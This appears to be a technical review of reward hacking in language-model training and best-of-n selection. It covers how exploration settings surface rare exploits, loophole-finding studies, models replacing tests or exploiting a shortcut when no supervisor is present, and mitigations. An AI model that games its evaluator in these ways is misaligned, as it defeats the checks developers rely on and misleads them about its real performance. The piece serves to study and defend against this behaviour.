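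How much the padding lowers the true reward is uncertain. In the original runs, it left the true reward 0.22 lower than training with the exact reward did. In ten runs with new software and varying settings, the padding also lowered it every time, but only by 0.02 to 0.10. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap, including numerical precision and the number of parameters they trained, but none accounted for it. With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero until they gave the model more preparatory training on the task, after which the loss rose to 0.09.

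## What do entropy bonuses and other exploration methods put within reach?

A policy usually becomes less varied as reinforcement learning goes on, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common at the expense of all others. Researchers measure this variety by *entropy*. For the next token (a word or word fragment) it is

$$H=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\ln\pi_\theta(v),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain which token comes next, and greatest when every token is equally likely. If it drops too early, researchers speak of *entropy collapse*, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Let It Calm* as a premature narrowing of what the model generates.

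Practitioners try to prevent entropy collapse because a narrow policy stops learning. GRPO gains nothing from a group of answers that all score the same. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only for accuracy settle into narrow habits, and that their performance then levels off or falls. The damage can also be hard to reverse. *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a policy that has begun to repeat itself rarely samples the coherent answers it would need to recover.

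Entropy bonuses and other exploration methods make rare outputs appear more often, or become common faster once they have appeared. A rare output may be a clever solution or an exploit, and most of these methods treat the two alike.

### What each method does to a rare output

*Temperature* is the simplest of them. A language model computes a number $h_v$ for each token and turns these numbers into probabilities:

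$$\pi(v)=\frac{e^{h_v/\tau}}{\sum_{v'}e^{h_{v'}/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, and a higher value evens out the probabilities. Suppose an exploit depends on one unusual choice, which the model makes once in 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, and the model otherwise always makes the same alternative choice. At a temperature of 1.2 it makes the unusual choice about once in 317 times, and at 0.6 only about once in 100,000. If the exploit needs two such choices, its probability is one in a million at a temperature of 1 and about ten times higher at 1.2. The gain is smaller in a real vocabulary, where thousands of other unlikely tokens also become more probable, many of them nonsense.

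Hou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics at several temperatures. It scored 78 per cent on one benchmark after training at 0.9, 86 per cent at 1.2 and 85 per cent at 1.3. Yang and colleagues start each answer at a high temperature and gradually lower it, because the early tokens determine the answer's direction. The high starting temperature probably also helps a policy find exploits that depend on the overall approach, such as replacing the tests instead of solving the problem.

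*Larger groups* give a rare output more chances to appear. An output with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ answers with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If the policy produces it once in 1,000 answers, that probability is 0.8 per cent with 8 answers and 6.2 per cent with 64, the number that Hou and colleagues used. In GRPO, group size also affects how strongly the update reinforces a lone success. Its advantage in a group of $G$ answers is $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, which is 2.5 for a group of 8 and 7.9 for a group of 64. With the same total number of answers per step, a lone exploit therefore gets about three times the weight in the larger groups.

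*Looser clipping* matters only after an exploit has first been drawn. GRPO takes its update rule from an older algorithm, PPO, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.001 can rise to about 0.0012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Because the limit restricts rare tokens most, many developers now allow larger increases than decreases. If an exploit depends on one token and earns a reward in every batch, that token's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 34 batches with a limit of 20 per cent, or about 25 with a limit of 28 per cent.

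An *entropy bonus* adds variety to the objective itself. Leaving out the prompt, the policy now maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\alpha\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi(y),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The probabilities must sum to 1, which brings in a constant $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives $r(y)-\alpha\ln\pi(y)-\alpha-\lambda=0$, and so

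$$\pi^*(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

The starting policy does not appear in this formula, so at the optimum, an exploit that scores as well as a correct answer is as probable as that answer, however rare the exploit was at first.

No run reaches this optimum, and reaching it would be undesirable. With $\alpha=0.05$, an output with a reward of 1 is about 485 million times as probable as one with a reward of 0. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so gibberish would get almost all the probability. Developers therefore give the bonus a small weight, usually apply it token by token, and stop training long before the optimum. Hou and colleagues also gave a reward of −1 to garbled or repetitive answers.

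*Curiosity bonuses*, which come from work on games and robots, reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained a second network to predict what the agent would observe next, and used the prediction error as the reward. As the agent revisits a place, the predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so the agent moves on. One version, trained without access to the game score, scored better than random play in 75 per cent of 48 Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because game designers arrange their games so that a curious player makes progress.

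### Where training is heading and what it can draw

Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

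Solving the definition for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The last sum is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to $\pi$, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy gives each output its probability under the reference times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference gives every output the same probability.

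Now take an exploit that the starting model produces once in a million times. The evaluator gives it 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta=0.05$, the factor $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so the exploit has a weight of 485 against a weight of 1 for all other outputs together. It ends with 99.8 per cent of the probability. The result is very sensitive to $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Exploit's share at the optimum |
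|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% |
| 0.07 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% |

This sensitivity is one reason why developers use the penalty as a safeguard as well.

Training moves the policy toward the optimum, but a run may never reach it. In 300 steps of 256 answers, the policy writes 76,800 answers. If the exploit's probability stays at one in a million per answer, the chance that it appears at least once is 7.4 per cent. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' unplanted model, which exploited nothing in 300 steps.

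Exploration makes rare exploits more likely to appear. At a temperature of 1.2, the exploit that needs two unusual choices has a probability of about one in 100,000, and its chance of appearing during the run rises from 7 to 54 per cent. But an exploit rarely spreads after appearing only once. An exploit's probability can also rise without any exploration method when training reinforces related answers, as probably happened in *Gaia2*.

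### Does more exploration mean more exploits?

Very few studies change only the temperature or the entropy bonus and then measure exploits. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated environments, each with written rules and a points system. In a social media environment, for example, a plan earns a point for every thousand views and loses 100 points if the platform suspends the account. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes a plan in ordinary language, and another language model identifies the plan's actions and scores them. After each successful exploit, the system adds a rule against it to the next prompt.

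For 32 of the environments, Liu and colleagues took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then measured what share of the removed amendments the policy's plans would have made necessary. In three of these environments, on insider trading, corporate tax and bankruptcy, they varied one training setting at a time:

| Setting | Known loopholes found |
|---|---|
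| Temperature 0.3 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 67% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 70% |
| Temperature 1.0, no entropy bonus | 70% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 80% |
| Temperature 1.0, entropy bonus 0.001 | 63% |
| Temperature 1.0, entropy bonus 0.01 | 73% |
| Temperature 1.0, entropy bonus 0.1 | 67% |

Higher temperatures went with more loopholes, as one would expect, but the evidence is weak. In the insider-trading environment alone, the share went from 30 to 60 per cent and back to 30 as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.7, so chance could account for much of the trend. The entropy bonus showed no pattern. The study also counts how many different loopholes the policy found during training, not how often the trained policy cheats.

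Temperature has a different effect once an exploit has become a model's most probable answer, because less randomness then leads to more cheating. One model that Khalifa and colleagues trained on the arithmetic puzzle cheated in 85 per cent of its answers at a temperature of 1, and in 96 per cent when it always chose the most likely token.

More exploration can also help a policy escape an exploit. If right answers are too rare for the policy to sample, exploration may lead it to try them before it settles on the exploit. This works only if the evaluator scores the right answers higher than the exploit.

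That condition matters for *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which used GRPO to train language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games presented as text. In one game, a simplified boat race, the proxy reward gives points for crossing arrows in the right direction, while the true reward measures progress around the track. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of proxy reward and close to 0 of true reward.

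An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 left the exploit in place, and a weight of 0.1 made the models write incoherent text. In another game, where a shortcut loses points only while a supervisor is present, telling the model to look for alternatives delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao call both cases failures of exploration, because the models never sampled a full lap or the safe route. They think an entropy bonus varies individual tokens, whereas the agent would need to commit to a different route for many steps.

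Their figures suggest another explanation. In the boat race, a larger, untrained model completed laps but earned only 24 points by the proxy, compared with 22 for stepping back and forth. In the other game, the shortcut earns more than the safe route when the supervisor is absent. Even if a policy had found the intended behaviour, the proxy would have rewarded it only slightly more than the exploit in the boat race, and less in the other game. In a third game, where the proxy and the true reward are the same, small models learned to walk into the water because ending the game quickly loses fewer points than wandering about. One run of the largest model found the real goal and scored close to the maximum. Better exploration could plausibly have led the other runs of that game to the goal, since it earns far more than walking into the water.

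### A bonus is another evaluator

An exploration bonus is also a score, so a policy can exploit it. The classic case is the *noisy TV*. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes a curious agent, rewarded for prediction error, in a maze with a television that shows random channels. The agent can't predict the next picture, so its prediction error never falls and it stays in front of the screen. Burda and colleagues note that an agent that controls a source of randomness can reward itself without making progress.

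*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the method and the problem to work in 1991 by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed as a remedy rewarding a *fall* in prediction error instead of the error itself. Another remedy is to predict only the features of the scene that the agent can affect, but this fails when the agent has a remote control for the television.

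OpenAI's solution was to have the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network that receives the same scene as input. The scene fully determines this output, so the prediction error mostly reflects how unfamiliar the scene is. With this error as a bonus, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which simple exploration almost never earns a point. OpenAI calls the method immune to the noisy TV, though a screen that never repeated a picture could presumably stay unfamiliar for a long time.

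*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that several standard bonuses have this flaw. In its example, an agent operates a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent must permanently choose between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off, and keeping a display of random digits and colours running. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so watching it teaches the agent nothing. Yet the best policy skips the inspection if the bonus rewards rarely seen observations over a long enough period, surprising observations, or control over what appears next. A bonus that adds up the information gained about the world, without discounting later gains, avoids the flaw when there are finitely many possible worlds. These results concern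 the best policy under each bonus and don't show whether training would find it.

Automatically designed bonuses can still have this problem. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a computer search over four generic drives produced a bonus that helped an agent on its training tasks and on a new one. But when the environment included a reset action that was absent during the search, learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one with no bonus.

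Language models have their own version of the noisy-television problem. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that when a model only writes text, all the randomness comes from its own choice of tokens. A bonus for surprising text would therefore probably reward gibberish.

Some simpler bonuses have increased the behaviour they rewarded with little benefit. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and can use tools to examine them. Ordinary training reduced its tool use from 20 to 2 per cent. A reward for using tools raised this to 100 per cent, but accuracy hardly improved, reaching 59.9 per cent. An entropy bonus produced a higher accuracy of 62.9 per cent, although the model ended up rarely using tools. Cheng and colleagues mention earlier work that rewarded words typical of reasoning, which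 taught the model to repeat those words without reasoning. Their own bonus increases the advantage of tokens the model is uncertain about, but by no more than half the size of the original advantage, so it cannot turn a penalty into a reward. The bonus also shrinks as the model grows more confident.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse of an entropy bonus by rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model for being certain of what it wrote. They hoped certainty could replace tests on programming problems. They compared four measures of certainty with GRPO using real tests. The best of the four reached 16.6 per cent on a coding benchmark by step 30, slightly above the 15.4 per cent that GRPO reached by step 100. All four measures then levelled off or declined, one to 9.3 per cent.

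The models had learned to write short answers, which score as more certain. Between steps 10 and 100, their average length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained on tests still averaged about 5,300. Certainty rose for right and wrong answers alike, so it became a worse guide to which were right. The lost variety was also hard to recover. Jin and colleagues took the model trained on the measure that declined most and continued training it with real tests. Accuracy reached 15.1 per cent when they started from step 50, but only 12.0 per cent when they started from step 105.

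### Can training go beyond what the starting model samples?

Researchers disagree about how far exploration can take a policy. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes the starting model more reliable at what it can already do. In their comparisons, trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with many. The ProRL project, also from 2025, trained for much longer and reported solutions to problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

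Both sides rely on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, pass@256 is 0.03 per cent, which no ordinary test could distinguish from zero. An ability that looks new may therefore be one the starting model already had, which training made a million times more common. Pass@k can also overstate the starting model's ability. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues report large gains at up to 256 attempts from their entropy method, so the result also depends on the training method.

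If training only sharpens, a developer can find the likely exploits beforehand by sampling many answers from the starting model. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an exploit of probability $p$ at least once, the developer needs about $3/p$ answers, which is three million if $p$ is one in a million. If training creates new abilities, no audit of the starting model is complete, and the developer has to keep checking for exploits as the policy changes.

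Liu and colleagues' loophole study gives some direct evidence because it compares training with methods that leave the model unchanged. Each method was limited to 60 plans per environment, which for reinforcement learning meant ten rounds of six. In *iterated prompting*, the model saw the same growing list of new rules, but its parameters stayed fixed. On the social-media environment, the best plan from iterated prompting scored 720 points, and reinforcement learning scored about 25 times as much.

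That ratio exaggerates the difference in reach, because points for views have no upper limit and one good plan can earn any number of them. The shares of known loopholes found are much closer together:

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted, in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans from the unchanged model | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Iterated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |
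| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

On real regulations, reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, but sampling the unchanged model found nearly nine-tenths as many. Reinforcement learning had no lead on the planted loopholes, and plain sampling did better in the invented worlds. The real loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about them. A single plan can also match many known amendments. One for buying airline tickets matched nine of ten, partly by suggesting that travellers book a cheaper flight to a further destination and get off at the stopover.

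So far this favours the sharpening view. A loophole that the starting model mentions in one plan out of 1,000 has a 6 per cent chance of appearing among 60 plans, so most of what training found must have been fairly common already or become common within ten updates. However, models trained only on the real regulations went on to find more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on those environments, by over 15 percentage points at the best checkpoint. That would also put them ahead of plain sampling. This result counts against the sharpening view because it suggests that the models had learned a way of looking for loopholes that carried over to rules they had never seen.

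## Does picking the best of many samples exploit an evaluator without any training?

Best-of-n selection improves a model's answers without changing its parameters. For each prompt, the developer draws $n$ outputs, scores them with the evaluator and keeps the highest-scoring one. The outputs also don't influence each other, so any exploit that gets selected is something the model already writes occasionally.

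Suppose an evaluator scores a model's outputs as follows. 30 per cent are good and get 1, 69.9 per cent are bad and get 0, and 0.1 per cent are exploits, which are worthless but get 2. Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs returns an exploit if there is at least one among them, which has probability $1-0.999^n$. It returns a good output if there are no exploits and at least one good output, which has probability $0.999^n-0.699^n$.

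| Samples | Good output | Exploit | Bad output | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 69.9% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 96% | 1% | 3% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0% | 1.63 |

The chance of a good output peaks at 98 per cent with 16 samples and then falls, but the average score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the scores won't see the decline.

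### How far selection moves the model

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula behind this table. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random output scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, selection returns $y$ with probability

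$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

The probability that best-of-$n$ selection picks $y$ is at most $n\,[F(y)-F^-(y)]$, or $n$ times the probability of $y$ under the base model. If the model writes an exploit once in a million samples, the chance of picking it from 1,000 samples is at most 0.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. The limit also no longer holds for selection if developers train the model on the selected outputs and then select again. Two rounds of best-of-100 could multiply an exploit's probability by up to 10,000 if the retrained model reproduced the selection exactly. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2, an open model, on best-of-$n$ picks.

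Researchers usually measure the shift by its KL divergence from the base model. To calculate it, replace each output by its score percentile $u$, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the base model. All $n$ samples fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the percentile of the winner has density $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for the base model. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

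because the last integral equals $-1/n$. This comes to 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers took as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the samples rarely contain duplicates. Otherwise it can be far too high. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the evaluator prefers one of them, selection can at most make that answer certain, which is a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with $n$.

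### Over-optimization curves

Most later work starts from the measurements Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

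The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's average gold score set to zero, the curves were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and has lost its entire gain at twice that distance. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and the gain is gone at 16 nats, which would take some 24 million samples. The decline is slow in terms of samples because the divergence grows only with their logarithm. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with 60,000.

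Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell later and less. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain. Gao and colleagues point out that this makes KL divergence a poor basis for comparing the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. The gold model stands in for human judges, so none of these curves include the errors people make when judging answers.

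### Why the tail of the errors decides the outcome

Not every noisy evaluator produces such a fall. Suppose that the score $U$ is the true value $V$ plus an independent error $X$, where both are normally distributed around zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}\,u.$$

A sample with a higher score always has a higher expected value, though the difference in value is smaller than the scores suggest. Picking the top-scoring sample selects partly for lucky errors, but it never lowers the expected value, however many samples there are.

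*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome can reverse when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. In both columns of the table below, $V$ has variance 1 and the errors have variance 3. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
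|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.20 |

An output can score 20 with an error of 20 and a true value of 0, or with an error of 18 and a true value of 2. With normal errors, an error of 18 is about 300,000 times as likely as an error of 20, so a very high score is strong evidence of at least some true value. With the heavy-tailed errors, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so the score is evidence of little except a huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the required score grows, the expected true value of an output that reaches it returns to the average for unselected outputs, provided that the errors are independent of the true value and have a heavy enough tail compared with the true value's. If the errors are independent and light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

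They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the other scored both random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed. A directed search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest rewards, for text that the chat model would almost never write.

Light-tailed errors seem to contradict the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the curves fall because a reward model's errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, the evaluator makes large errors only on outputs of middling quality and scores everything else correctly. The errors are normally distributed, but with enough samples the highest scores all go to middling outputs.

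*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n selection when the true reward has an upper limit, as correctness does. If the evaluator's errors are independent and normal, the true reward of the selected output approaches the maximum as n grows. If the tail of the errors falls exactly exponentially, the reward plateaus, and with heavier tails it returns to the average for a random output. If the errors are normal but vary most for the worst outputs, selection can do worse than a random pick.

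For right and wrong answers the contest is easy to calculate. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ normal scores lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about $n^*$ samples, where

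$$\ln n^*=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. If it is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000. Small differences in spread can therefore affect whether anyone would notice the problem.

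### How common is the decline?

The two 2026 papers seem to disagree about how often this happens. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, and found that failures at the top of the score range were rare and all occurred in code generation. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers to each problem, for 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Yano and colleagues take this as a sign that reward hacking is frequent.

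The number of samples can explain much of the difference. Gui and colleagues had 32 answers per prompt in those 65 cases, and by their theory, a flaw affecting the top fraction $\delta$ of outputs stays almost invisible until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. In the worked example at the start, the chance of a good output is only about 1 percentage point below its peak at 32 samples, which is easy to miss, but 61 points below at 1,000. A curve that looks flat or is still rising at 32 samples is therefore weak evidence of what happens with more samples.

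Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled test with 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. With one reward model, Tulu, accuracy showed no clear decline as the number of samples grew when the model was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The decline was no longer clear when they masked the question but kept its place in the input, so the failure was probably due more to the unusual format than to the missing information.

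### Knowing when to stop

The simplest protection is to draw fewer samples. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the *hacking threshold* as the point beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence go on rising. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of outputs with both kinds of score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the $n$ at which the expected true reward stops changing:

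$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0,$$

where $r^*(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. For the worked example, the solution is $n\approx16$. The developer needs true rewards for this calibration, perhaps from people or from a judge too expensive to use every time.

The method relies on a single peak, which isn't guaranteed, although Khalaf and colleagues state it as a theorem for any bounded true reward. If the worked example also included a superb output that the model writes once in ten million times and the evaluator scores at 3, the chance of getting something worthwhile would rise, fall as the exploits took over, and rise again once $n$ reached the millions. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than the curve that relates score percentile to true reward. If that second curve has one peak, stopping at the first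 sign of decline is right.

Another option is to keep $n$ fixed and select less greedily. *Soft best-of-n* picks an output with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \tilde r(y)}$, so a small $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly random and a large one gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy altered to rank the top 5 per cent of answers in reverse. From around 50 samples on, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave a true reward about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on preference labels from a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels reversed. Where hacking appeared, tuning $n$ or $\lambda$ recovered the peak true reward. Some proxies' scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, and for those it was best not to select.

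Yano and colleagues try to decide when to stop sampling without using true rewards. As the samples for a prompt come in, they fit two normal curves to the scores, treat the curve with the higher mean as the right answers, and stop at the estimated crossover $n^*$. This gave better accuracy with fewer samples on problems where best-of-n declined, but no gain in accuracy on the rest. The rule also assumes that right answers score higher on average, which would be false if the reward model consistently gave higher scores to some style of wrong answer.

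### Is plain best-of-n the right way to use a flawed evaluator?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that tuning $n$ cannot fully solve the problem, because the same $n$ must be large enough to find a good output and small enough to avoid the evaluator's errors.

How many samples a good output takes depends on the base model's *coverage*. For a better policy $\pi^*$ that one hopes to match, they define

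$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ writes only the good outputs of the worked example, in their usual proportions, $C$ is $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. Let $\varepsilon$ be the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the base model's ordinary outputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most about

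$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

The second term follows from the ceiling derived earlier. Selection makes no output more than $n$ times as likely, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error among selected outputs is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is 1.03 for 10 samples, 0.20 for 100 and 0.33 for 1,000. It falls to its minimum of 0.19 at about 160 samples.

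No method can guarantee a shortfall much below $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which is 0.03 here. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems best-of-n stays well above this floor for every $n$. Its shortfall there shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so making the evaluator's error 1,000 times smaller makes the shortfall only 100 times smaller. These are worst cases. If the base model gives every output of $\pi^*$ a reasonable probability, a well-tuned best-of-n comes close to the floor.

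Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight of

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tilde r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

The developer sets $\beta$, and the algorithm computes the threshold $\lambda$ that makes the weights average 1 over the samples. It then picks an output with probability proportional to its weight. Outputs with higher scores get more weight, but the highest-scoring one isn't always picked. In the worked example, $\beta=0.1$ gives a threshold of 0.67 and weights of 3.3 for a good output and 13.3 for an exploit. The algorithm then returns a good output 98.7 per cent of the time and an exploit 1.3 per cent of the time, and additional samples don't change these shares. Plain best-of-n returned a good output 98.1 per cent of the time at its peak, but only 37 per cent of the time at 1,000 samples.

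The choice of $\beta$ still matters. With $\beta=0.01$ the exploit's share in the example is 10 per cent, and with 0.001 the algorithm returns only exploits. The method makes extra computation safe, but someone still has to decide how far to trust the evaluator. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy didn't fall.

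Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the average true reward of these methods may mean little when the evaluator learned from comparisons between pairs of answers. They instead use the win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the selected answer to another one. They prove that the earlier approaches are suboptimal by this measure. Best-of-n can still be hacked, and they propose a variant that provably prevents hacking while remaining statistically optimal.

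### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The corrections so far treat all high scores as equally suspect. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. This reverses the curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for observations it predicts badly. They train a small network on the base model's own answers to training problems, so that it learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network's prediction error on a new answer indicates how unusual the answer is, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward.

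They tested the method, which they call *caution*, with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 samples per problem. The table gives the accuracy at the best number of samples, then at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
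| Caution alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and also improved on the best result without it. Yu and colleagues had trained the small network only on GSM8K problems. On the two other, harder collections, caution still helped, but ignoring the reward model worked better. This suggests that the reward model was close to useless there, so those results are weaker evidence that caution can make up for a good evaluator's flaws.

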